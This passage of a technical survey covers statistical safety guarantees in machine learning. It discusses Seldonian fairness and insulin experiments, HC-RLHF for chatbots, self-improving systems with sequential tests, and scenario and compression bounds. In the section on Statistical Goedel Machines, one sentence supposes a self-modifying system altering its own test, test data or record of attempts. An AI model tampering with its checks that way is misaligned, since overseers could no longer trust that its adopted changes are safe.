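When Thomas and colleagues added a penalty for disparity, they needed a weight of about 4.9 to bring the average disparity down to 0.1. Half that weight left the disparity well above 0.1, and twice that weight made the predictions less accurate than necessary. They found the value by simulating 1,000 training sets and using the true distribution, which a real user could not do. A user can understand a limit of 0.1, which is a tenth of an aptitude point, but can't interpret a weight of 4.9 without knowing how large the prediction errors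 will be. *Conformal Policy Control* also describes stating limits directly as an advantage over tuning weights.

Even the right penalty weight controls only the average. The penalised method always returns a line, so on small training sets it often returned one that looked fair in the sample but was not.

In 200 trials at each amount of data, with disparity limited to 0.1 and δ set to 5%, the Seldonian procedure based on Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line over the limit. However, it needed data from around 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. A version based on Student's t-statistic needed around 10,000 and returned a line over the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

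A user can combine the two approaches by adding a penalty to the candidate search and keeping the safety test. A badly chosen penalty weight then leads to inaccurate models or refusals to return a model, instead of unfair predictions.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues then used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. They used the t-statistic version and allowed the average prediction error to differ between men and women by at most 0.05, with δ set to 5%.

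Three standard methods (linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest) had disparities of 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. They tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The Seldonian versions had disparities of 0.01 to 0.03 but were slightly less accurate overall.

A penalty with a weight of 0.1 barely helped, leaving a disparity of 0.26. A weight of 1.0 reduced it to 0.04, which is within the limit, so penalties can work if the weight is right. But the right weight for the simulated applicants was 4.9, which supports the complaint that users cannot reuse a weight from one problem on another.

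This experiment provides little evidence about the 5% failure probability. The procedure predicted each student's grades after training on all the other students. This took 43,303 training runs, but any two of the training sets were identical except for one student in each, whereas δ is the probability of failure over freshly drawn data sets.

A second experiment tested the failure probability more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature.

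| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

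Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each amount of training data. In each trial, they drew a training set at random and measured the resulting model's fairness on a larger sample of the remaining students. The Seldonian procedures broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for all five definitions of fairness and all amounts of data. Standard methods usually broke it, regardless of the amount of data.

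Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, did better than the standard ones, but each exceeded the limit under at least one definition. The comparison is partly unfair, because neither method was built for all five definitions. Fairlearn, for instance, had to enforce equalized odds as a stand-in for three of the definitions. It is more telling that both methods often returned unfair models from small training sets even under definitions they were built for. Neither had a safety test to reject a model that only looked fair in the sample.

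The Seldonian procedures' reliability came with lower accuracy in some cases, and they often returned no model when data were scarce. With enough data, they were about as accurate as the best alternatives. The tolerances were illustrative and some were loose, so the experiment shows that the procedures can stay within a stated limit, but not that users would accept these particular limits.

### Testing new insulin settings on old data

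A safety test for grade prediction can run any candidate model on held-out students and measure its errors. Testing a candidate policy, or rule, for choosing medical treatments is harder, because the policy might have chosen a different treatment from the one the patient received, and medical records only show what happened after the treatment received.

Importance weighting gets around this by giving each record a weight:

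weight = probability of the recorded decision under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the old policy gave a low dose on half the days and a high dose on the other half, while the new one would give the low dose on 80% of days and the high dose on 20%. Low-dose days then get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and high-dose days a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If a measure of harm averages 1 on low-dose days and 5 on high-dose days, the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8, which is the same average the new policy would produce, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5.

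Weber and colleagues use this method to judge a bank's lending model by its effect on applicants' savings years later. They state that the old policy must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make, since otherwise some decisions would have no records to weight. A decision must also have the same effects whichever policy makes it.

The method needs more data when the weights are large. If the old policy made a decision 1% of the time and the new one always makes it, the weight is 100. The range b in Hoeffding's inequality can then grow a hundredfold, which would require 10,000 times as many records for the same margin of error.

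Thomas and colleagues applied importance weighting to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who injects insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The dose followed the rule

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

where CF and CR are settings that a doctor adjusts for each person. The doctor in this simulation specified a range for each, and the patient used a new random pair from those ranges every day. The learning procedure could then narrow the ranges to one of 27 smaller rectangles, each with a quarter of the original area.

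The new policy picks each pair of settings inside a rectangle four times as often as the old one, and never picks a pair outside it. Days with settings inside the rectangle therefore get a weight of 4, and all others get a weight of 0. A refinement drops the zero-weight days and rescales the rest, which here makes the estimate a plain average over roughly a quarter of the days. Thomas and colleagues also used a rough model of the patient to reduce the noise in these averages.

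The measure g was the prevalence of low blood sugar under the new settings minus its prevalence under the original ones, with extra weight on severe episodes. The limit thus allowed at most a 5% chance of changing the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common.

Because there were only 27 candidates, the procedure did not split the data. It computed a bound for each candidate and for the original settings, and allowed each of the 28 bounds a failure probability of 5%/28, or about 0.18%. For normally distributed averages, this widens the margin of error from 1.64 to about 2.9 standard errors. Among the candidates that passed, the procedure returned the one with the best estimated overall control of blood sugar.

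Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data. A comparison algorithm without the safety limit often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common, especially with few days of data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The procedure with the limit never returned such settings. It sometimes found an improvement after a month of data and always found one after about 180 days.

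Caution caused little delay in this case. The comparison algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its recommendations were safe, and by then the limited procedure was also returning new settings frequently.

Two hundred trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is below the 5% allowed. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment for ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each, and again report failure rates well below 5%. Those trials cover more patients but are weaker evidence about the rate, because even 32 trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 9%. All the patients came from a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. Thomas and colleagues do not propose using the procedure on real patients as it stands.

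The returned settings often made high blood sugar more common because the limit did not cover it. When Thomas and colleagues limited high blood sugar instead, none of the 27 candidates could improve the treatment without breaking the new limit, and the procedure returned No Solution Found in every trial. The framework therefore protects the user only against the harm that g measures, and Thomas and colleagues do not claim that it prevents harms the user never considered.

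### Refusals and the need for a fallback

A procedure that may return no model is useful only if that does not happen too often. Weber and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if a fair model exists, the probability that their procedure finds one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

The user also cannot tell from a refusal whether there was too little data or the demands were impossible to meet. Thomas and colleagues list explaining refusals as an open problem. Without an explanation, a user may be tempted to change something and try again, but k attempts can raise the chance of getting an unsafe model to as much as k times δ.

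If the algorithm refuses to return a model, something else has to make the decisions. In the insulin experiment, the doctor's original settings stay in place. A company that already has a working model can keep using it. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications in which the algorithm must return a model.

The fallback may also be unsafe. In the insulin experiment, g compares new settings with the old ones, so keeping the old ones leaves g at zero. The grade experiment instead set an absolute limit on disparity. If the university's existing method of judging applicants is more biased than that limit allows, a refusal leaves the bias in place but still counts as a success. When users set an absolute limit, they should measure the fallback against it too.

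### Guarantees that rest on approximations

Most of the successful results above come from what Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian algorithms. These replace Hoeffding's inequality with approximate methods such as Student's t-test, so the probability of returning an unsafe model is only approximately bounded by δ. Medical researchers rely on the same approximation, which is often accurate in large samples.

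For the simulated job applicants, the approximation reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of about 30. Many users will have enough data to apply the framework only if they use the approximation. Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their approximations plainly. They also warn against calling such an algorithm Seldonian under the assumption that the averages are normally distributed, because in real problems this will be only approximately true.

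Later work has continued to use the t-test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, study how to limit the disparity that any model could produce when other developers feed it numerical summaries of people. Their safety test trains a model, called an adversary, to produce as much disparity as possible from the summaries, and then computes an upper confidence bound on that disparity.

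In experiments on three data sets, the method stayed within its limits with the required probability. Six other methods either broke the limits in at least 10% of runs or predicted less well. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments used one found by ordinary training. If a stronger adversary exists, the true worst case is higher than the quantity the test bounds, and more safety data will not correct the error. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

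Even an exact confidence bound depends on the assumption that future situations come from the same distribution as the safety data. Weber and colleagues point out that this assumption is especially doubtful in their setting, because a bank that waits years to learn how its loans affected people will be testing its new model on data from an economy that may have changed. UMass' *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists extensions for changing environments, corrupted training data and populations with different demographics. It also lists work on machine-checked proofs of the guarantees, which can rule out errors in the mathematics but cannot show that a user's data meet the assumptions.

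## Training language models under such a limit

The Seldonian proof works for any candidate model, however the procedure finds it, so the candidate can be a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply the proof to a common way of training chatbots. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), adds a safety margin during training and a safety test at the end.

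### Rewards learned from human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a model that can already predict text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers to get a reference model. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that

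Pr( people prefer answer 1 ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r₂ − r₁ ) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn a higher average reward. If reward is the only objective, the model learns to exploit errors in the reward model and its answers get worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model). The HC-RLHF experiments set β to 0.1, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the new model as under the reference model loses about 0.7 points.

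A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a burglary. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate judgements of the two to fit their reward and cost models, and then trained the language model to

maximise average reward subject to average cost ≤ 0

During training, Safe RLHF scores each answer as its reward minus λ times its cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the user doesn't have to choose it. But Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples and always returns a model, without bounding the probability that the model's true average cost is above the limit.

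### A margin of safety during training

HC-RLHF splits its prompts into a candidate set and a safety set. On the candidate set it trains the language model under a stricter constraint than Safe RLHF's:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

The user chooses the threshold τ, which is zero or lower. The multiplier K is

K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_n / √n

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of prompts in the safety set. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t-distribution and are both about 1.3 when δ is 10%. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they worked well in practice. The extra caution offsets the optimism that comes from fitting the model to the candidate data.

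In the main experiments, the safety set had 4,000 prompts and each of four processors handled 32 answers at a time. K is then about 0.97 if B means the 32 answers on one processor, or about 0.5 if B means all 128. The batch term accounts for nearly all of K.

The standard deviation also changes which answers training encourages. Working through the method's gradient shows that, apart from a constant, an answer with cost C receives a penalty proportional to

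C + K × (C − average)² / (2 × standard deviation)

Suppose K is 1, the average cost is −5 and the standard deviation is 4. An answer with a cost of 3 is 8 points above the average cost, but its penalty is 16 points above that of an average answer. An answer with a cost of −13 has the same penalty as an average one, so the model gains nothing by being extremely safe on some prompts. This should reduce the problem that Peng and colleagues found with limits on averages, where very safe answers offset unsafe ones.

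### What the safety test guarantees

After training, the candidate answers every prompt in the safety set and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if

average cost + t_n × standard deviation / √n ≤ τ

and otherwise returns No Solution Found. (The published pseudocode compares the left-hand side with 0 instead of τ. That makes no difference when τ is 0, but with τ at −9 it would let through a model with an average cost of −3.)

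The guarantee is

Pr over D ( average cost of the returned model's answers ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the sample of prompts, together with the random numbers used in training. The average runs over all the prompts in a fixed distribution and over the model's own random answers to them. The guarantee limits neither the share of harmful answers nor the harm on prompts of a new kind.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues treat the cost model as given, not as part of D, so δ does not include the chance that an unlucky sample of human judgements produced a bad cost model. The proof also requires safety prompts that were not used to fit the cost model, since its scores on prompts it was fitted to may be unrepresentative.

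Even the meaning of τ = 0 is uncertain. In Safe RLHF, people also label each answer safe or unsafe, which teaches the cost model to score a borderline answer as zero. HC-RLHF omits these labels and trains the cost model only on comparisons between answers. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 10 points to every answer's cost would fit them equally well, and zero need not be the boundary between safe and harmful. A user could fix this by scoring some answers that people consider borderline and setting τ to match.

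Labels do not entirely remove the difficulty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of harmless answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored at 0.70 and 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe. It attributes such errors to the comparisons, which force one of two harmless answers to have the higher cost. It trains its own cost model on labels alone.

The t-test makes the guarantee approximate, but with 4,000 prompts the approximation is probably good unless a few answers have enormous costs. Hoeffding's inequality would give an exact guarantee if the developer capped costs at −20 and 20, but the guarantee would apply only to the capped costs, which understate the worst answers. If the standard deviation of the costs is 5, the t-test adds a margin of about 0.10 to the average. Hoeffding's inequality would add about 0.68. The training target already includes a margin of about 2.5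 or 4.8, depending on the meaning of B, so a candidate that meets the target should pass either test.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues suggest that the user might go back to a base model if the candidate fails the test. That could be a poor fallback. In later experiments with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, Chittepu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model gave safe answers only 55% of the time before reinforcement learning.

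### Comparison with Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained three small models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases for Llama3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training. For a more independent judgement, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers to 100 new prompts.

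| | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The gains in harmlessness are modest. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a gap as large as 46 to 29 would still occur about 6% of the time. The gains in helpfulness are clearer, which is surprising because the method's only stated change is a stricter safety constraint. The learning algorithm may partly explain them. HC-RLHF uses a form of REINFORCE that compares two answers to the same prompt, while Safe RLHF normally uses PPO. An experiment that changed only the constraint would show how much of the gains come from it.

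In another experiment, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained the Llama model with each method at thresholds of τ = 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. They then measured the average cost on a large held-out set. The HC-RLHF models met every threshold, while the Safe RLHF models missed those at −9 and −12.

They ran each setting only once and acknowledge that this gives little evidence about failure rates. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because HC-RLHF aims well below the threshold, while Safe RLHF aims only for an average cost no higher than the threshold and leaves no room for error. When a threshold is hard to reach, Safe RLHF's models can easily end up above it.

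Adding the safety test to Safe RLHF would have given it the same guarantee, and the test would probably have rejected the two models that failed. The benefit of the stricter constraint is that the test rejects fewer models. Reporting how often each method's candidates passed would have made the comparison more informative.

### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest Qwen model, with τ at 0 and δ at 10%. Each run used 1,000 prompts drawn at random from existing data, with repeats allowed (bootstrap resampling). All 30 runs returned a model, and each model's average cost was below the threshold on a large held-out set.

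A procedure that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting through 30 independent trials without a failure. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore only just enough to rule out a 10% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level, and too few to support a δ of 5%.

The trials were also not fully independent, since every run used the same cost model and drew on the same pool of prompts. How much this matters depends on the size of the pool, which they do not report. If it held tens of thousands of prompts, any two runs would have had only a few in common. If they resampled a single set of 1,000, any two runs would have shared well over half of their distinct prompts, and the results would be weak evidence of what would happen with fresh data.

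Another weakness is that every candidate passed the safety test, so the same procedure without the test would have had the same perfect record. The trials suggest that the strict training constraint produces models with a low average cost when τ is 0, but they provide no evidence that the test would catch a model over the limit.

A better check, which would need no more training runs, would be to take a model whose average cost is slightly above τ, score its answers to a very large collection of prompts, and draw thousands of safety sets from those scores. The share of sets on which the model passed would show whether the t-test lets through unsafe models more than 10% of the time. This would not test the training, but the proof does not depend on the training.

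### Uncertain preferences and repeated updates

Unlike HC-RLHF, a related algorithm called POSTPI does not rely on a given scoring model. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present it in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, where they treat people's preferences as the random data. The user chooses a starting policy, and POSTPI has at most a probability δ of returning a policy that performs worse than the starting one under the true reward, which nobody observes. This guarantee requires some assumption about how people's choices reflect the true reward. As in the insulin experiment, keeping the starting policy always satisfies the limit. They tested POSTPI on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, not on language models.

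Language model developers also update their systems many times, and a 5% chance of error at every update soon adds up. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that a system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data, and one way to set the error allowed for test number k is

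δ / ( k × (k + 1) )

If δ is 5%, the first test may err with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the third with 0.42%. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. Rejected changes use up their allowance too, so a developer cannot simply keep trying until something passes.

Keeping to the limit requires more data. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a developer wants a 90% chance of confirming a true improvement of 0.01. With a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, about 240,000 test situations are enough for the first attempt and about 370,000 for the tenth. If the score measures safety, the limit covers the chance of ever adopting a less safe version. This holds only if the system cannot alter the test, the test data or the record of past attempts, which Wu and colleagues assume.

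In one of their simulations, a program made 40 successive choices about whether to change its settings for a numerical task. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was harmful or had no effect. Their experiment with a neural network was much smaller. It involved two proposed updates to an image classifier, and the test accepted one and rejected the other.

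*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies this kind of test to language model agents. The language model itself stays fixed, and the agent may change only a small add-on and the software around the model. On 52 programming tasks, the method's components raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. These results measure coding ability, not harm, and Wu and colleagues note that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe.

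### No comparable work on frontier models

No published work up to late 2026 appears to apply such a limit to training a frontier model. The largest language models trained with HC-RLHF have three billion parameters, and most later work on safe fine-tuning omits the failure probability.

Two later methods come from the same research group. The risk-sensitive method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* controls the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, but sets no limit δ on the probability of returning an unsafe model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged. They have it write several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They estimate λ from a small sample of prompts, and prove that the estimate is close to the best value if the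 sample is large enough. This method is meant to limit average cost, and it has no safety test that could reject the result.

For models with up to nine billion parameters, Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse, but they don't bound the probability that training exceeds this limit. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents to choose sets of actions that meet a stated coverage rate. Its guarantee holds only in the long run and assumes that training converges, so it gives no failure probability after a finite amount of data.

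Generating and scoring 4,000 answers costs very little compared with training a large model, so the expense of the safety test is unlikely to be the obstacle. Developers will probably find it harder to commit in advance to one measure of harm, keep the safety prompts out of every stage of development, and accept getting no model after an expensive training run.

A model's size matters most when training has to be repeated. Wu and colleagues distinguish between evidence about one finished model, which comes from fresh test examples, and evidence about a training method, which comes from fresh training runs. The developer of a very large model can afford thousands of examples but not thirty full runs, so they could not check δ by counting failures across runs, as the HC-RLHF experiment tried to do. They would have to rely on the proof and its assumptions.

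## Guarantees from sampled constraints

A Seldonian safety test uses up data that could have improved the model. Control engineers at Italian universities developed the scenario approach, which for some problems doesn't require setting data aside for a test. A developer randomly draws N situations, called scenarios, and chooses the best model that behaves acceptably in all of them. The developer can then use the same scenarios to bound how often the model will misbehave in new situations.

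Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, laid the foundations. They replaced the chance constraint on a model, which is usually too hard to compute, with N ordinary constraints:

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ, Wᵢ) ≤ 0 for each i from 1 to N

W₁ to W_N are the scenarios, and g(θ, W) is positive if the model θ misbehaves in situation W. The bound holds for every distribution of situations, so the developer only needs independent draws from the distribution and doesn't have to know what it is.

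The solution works in most situations but may fail in the rest. In one of Calafiore and Campi's examples, the objective to be minimized must be at least a million to handle a situation that arises one time in a million, but can be zero in all other situations. A sample of a few thousand scenarios will almost certainly miss the rare situation, so the scenario solution has an objective of zero and fails when that situation arises.

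### A filter with one threshold

A hypothetical case with one adjustable setting shows why no second sample is needed. A developer puts a filter behind a finished chatbot to score each answer for harm and block any answer whose score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless answers, so the developer randomly samples N harmful answers and picks the highest threshold that still blocks them all, which is the lowest score in the sample.

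The violation rate is the share of new harmful answers that get past the filter. It exceeds 1% only if none of the N sampled answers came from the lowest-scoring 1% of harmful answers, which has probability 0.99^N. With 299 answers, this probability is just under 5%. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the chatbot or the filter, because the developer fixed both models before drawing the sample.

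The threshold depended only on the answer with the lowest score. The developer could have deleted any of the other 298 answers and ended up with the same filter.

### Support constraints

A scenario is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. The filter has one support constraint. A convex problem with d decision variables (the quantities that the developer can adjust) has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the developer draws.

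This limit leads to a guarantee about the average violation rate. Suppose the developer draws N + 1 scenarios, sets one aside at random and solves the problem with the other N. If the scenario set aside is not a support constraint of the full problem, leaving it out does not change the solution, so the solution satisfies it. The solution can therefore violate it only if it is one of the support constraints, and at most d of the N + 1 scenarios are. The violation rate, averaged over all the samples the developer might have drawn, is thus at most d/(N + 1).

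Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn this average into a statement about single samples. Under this inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The result requires N to be at least d/(εδ) − 1 (scenario papers write β for δ). With ten variables, a tolerance of 1% and a failure probability of one in a million, the bound is about a billion scenarios.

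Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found a far better bound. For any convex problem with d decision variables,

Pr( violation rate > ε ) ≤ sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that an event with probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent tries. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, as for the filter.

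The proof is easiest for "fully supported" problems, which always have exactly d support constraints. Take any d of the scenarios, solve the problem with those alone, and let v be the violation rate of the result. These d scenarios are the support constraints of the full problem if their solution also satisfies the other N − d scenarios, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−d). Exactly one group of d scenarios supports the full solution, so the probabilities for all C(N, d) groups add up to 1. This has to be true for every N from d upwards, and only one distribution of v makes it so: the chance that v is at most α must be α^d. Adding up the cases in which v exceeds ε then gives

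C(N, d) × ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − v)^(N−d) × d × v^(d−1) dv

which equals the sum above. For fully supported problems the formula is therefore exact, and no better bound can hold for all convex problems. The rest of the proof shows that problems with fewer support constraints can only do better.

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 points scattered on a plane. They fit the narrowest band between two parallel lines that contains every point. The band has three variables (slope, height and width), so by the theorem, the chance that more than 1% of new points will fall outside it is about one in 100,000. An earlier bound from the same line of research came to 48.4 for this problem, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

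### How many scenarios are enough

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple rule for the number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/δ) + d )

If ε is 1%, δ is one in a million and d is 10, this is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios, whereas the 2005 result required a billion.

| Decision variables, d | Tolerance, ε | Failure probability, δ | Sufficient scenarios |
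|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | one in a million | 4,764 |
| 10 | 1% | one in ten billion | 6,606 |
| 10 | 0.1% | one in a million | 47,632 |
| 1,000 | 1% | one in a million | 202,764 |
| 1 billion | 1% | one in a million | about 200 billion |

The rule requires somewhat more scenarios than necessary. For ten variables, a tolerance of 1% and a δ of one in 100,000, it requires 4,303, but Campi and Garatti calculate directly from the binomial sum that 2,942 are enough.

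Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, Campi, Garatti and Prandini suggest making it as small as 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, "in practice zero". But δ covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample. The chance that the scenarios are not independent, or come from the wrong distribution, is surely much larger than one in ten billion in most applications, and making δ smaller does not reduce it.

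In their main example, they designed a controller to suppress noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The three variables were the controller's two settings and the noise level to be minimised. With ε at 1% and δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the rule required 5,206 sampled versions of the system. The resulting controller kept the variance of the output at or below 1.16 in at least 99% of possible versions. A controller tuned to the expected coefficients gave a lower variance when those coefficients were correct, but let it exceed 1.16 for some of the others.

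Requiring success in every scenario can make the solution depend heavily on a few unusual ones. *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros, 2014) also gives a bound for solutions that violate r of the sampled scenarios. This bound multiplies a longer binomial sum by a counting factor that accounts for the choice of which scenarios to violate. With ten variables, ε at 1% and δ at one in a million, allowing ten violations roughly doubles the number of scenarios that the developer must draw.

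### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

A network with a billion parameters would need about 200 billion scenarios under the simple rule. The exact formula helps little, because in a fully supported problem the average violation rate is d/(N + 1), so even an average of 1% takes about 100 billion. With fewer scenarios than parameters, the binomial sum equals 1, so there is no guarantee. HC-RLHF's experiments used at most 76,000 prompts for models of up to three billion parameters. They could still get a guarantee because the number of prompts a held-out test needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

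The theorem also requires a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex. Without convexity, even a problem with one decision variable can have any number of support constraints. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, give an example. The decision is a whole number, each scenario rules out one number, and the procedure returns the smallest number that no scenario has ruled out. If a hundred scenarios rule out the numbers from 0 to 99, the procedure returns 100, and removing any one of those scenarios would change the answer.

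Yet this procedure generalises well. Its answer has a high violation rate only if scenarios often rule out that particular number, and a scenario that common would almost certainly have appeared in the sample. The number of decision variables is therefore a poor guide to generalisation in non-convex problems, and a guarantee for them must be based on something else.

### Counting the examples that determine the solution

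One alternative, called "wait-and-judge", is to solve the problem first and then count the scenarios the solution depended on. This count is called the complexity. A network with a billion parameters might depend on only a few hundred examples. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended this approach to non-convex problems and to decision rules that do not optimise anything. *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) showed that the resulting risk estimates centre on the complexity divided by N.

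The developer can get a tighter bound by waiting until after training, when they can see how complicated the solution is. A bound fixed before training has to cover every distribution the data might come from, including those that lead to complicated solutions. The true violation rate may vary widely between problems, but it is seldom far above the observed complexity divided by N.

*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) puts this idea in a very general form, using compression functions, which select part of a data set. If the selected examples are enough to reconstruct the model, the others add nothing to it. The guarantee also requires a property the paper calls preference, which means that deleting unselected examples does not change the selection.

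Their theorem also removed a technical condition from earlier work that ruled out, among other things, exact duplicates. If two identical scenarios determine a solution, removing only one of them leaves the solution unchanged, so neither counts as a support constraint, and a simple count of support constraints would be too low. This matters for language models because their training data contain many repeated passages.

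Let k be the number of selected examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the chance that a new example would change the selection is at most the value of ε between 0 and 1 that solves

C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N) × sum over m from k to N − 1 of C(m, k) (1 − ε)^(m−k)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the solution is about 0.2% for k = 10, 1.3% for k = 100 and 11% for k = 1,000. The equation does not include the number of parameters and does not require convexity.

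A developer can keep a model that still misbehaves on some of its training data, but the bound will be higher because each example the model fails on counts towards k. For instance, a model that depends on 8 examples and fails on 3 others has a k of 11.

In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) constructed compression functions for which this bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ. They checked the construction by simulating a billion data sets of ten examples each, and the failure rate approached the allowed 5%. Lowering the bound for some values of k therefore requires raising it for others, unless we assume more than preference.

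Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, then proved a bound of k/N plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whatever the value of k. In the 2023 bound, the margin for large k shrinks more slowly, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N. The new margin is smaller when k and N are both large, but the 2023 bound is lower when k is very small, so the new result is consistent with Paccagnan and Tirlea's. The margin also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when a developer estimates the failure rate of a model that was fixed in advance. Reusing the training data for the guarantee therefore does not make the margin shrink more slowly, but the bound still includes k/N, which can be large.

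### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary training has no reason to depend on only a few examples, because every example in the data set nudges the weights of the network. Pick-to-Learn, a method by Paccagnan and colleagues, wraps around any training method and makes the result depend on a limited selection. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty selection.
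2. Test the model on all the examples outside the selection.
3. Add to the selection the example on which the model does worst.
4. Train the model on the selection alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes no errors on the examples outside the selection.

For a two-way classifier, the last condition means that the model assigns the correct label a probability above one half on every remaining example.

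The procedure has the preference property because each pick depends only on which example is worst. Deleting an example that was never the worst changes none of the picks, as long as the developer fixes the random seed and a rule for breaking ties. If the final model fails on a new example, including that example in the data would have made the procedure continue and changed the selection. The model's violation rate is therefore no higher than the probability that a new example changes the selection, which the theorem bounds. If training stopped after 100 picks from 10,000 examples, the network's violation rate would be at most about 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

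The unpicked examples work much like a held-out test set that the model has passed without an error. But the procedure used the test results to decide which examples to move into training, so the bound is higher than for an ordinary held-out test. In return, the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand how much data to reserve, and the model trains on the examples it did worst on.

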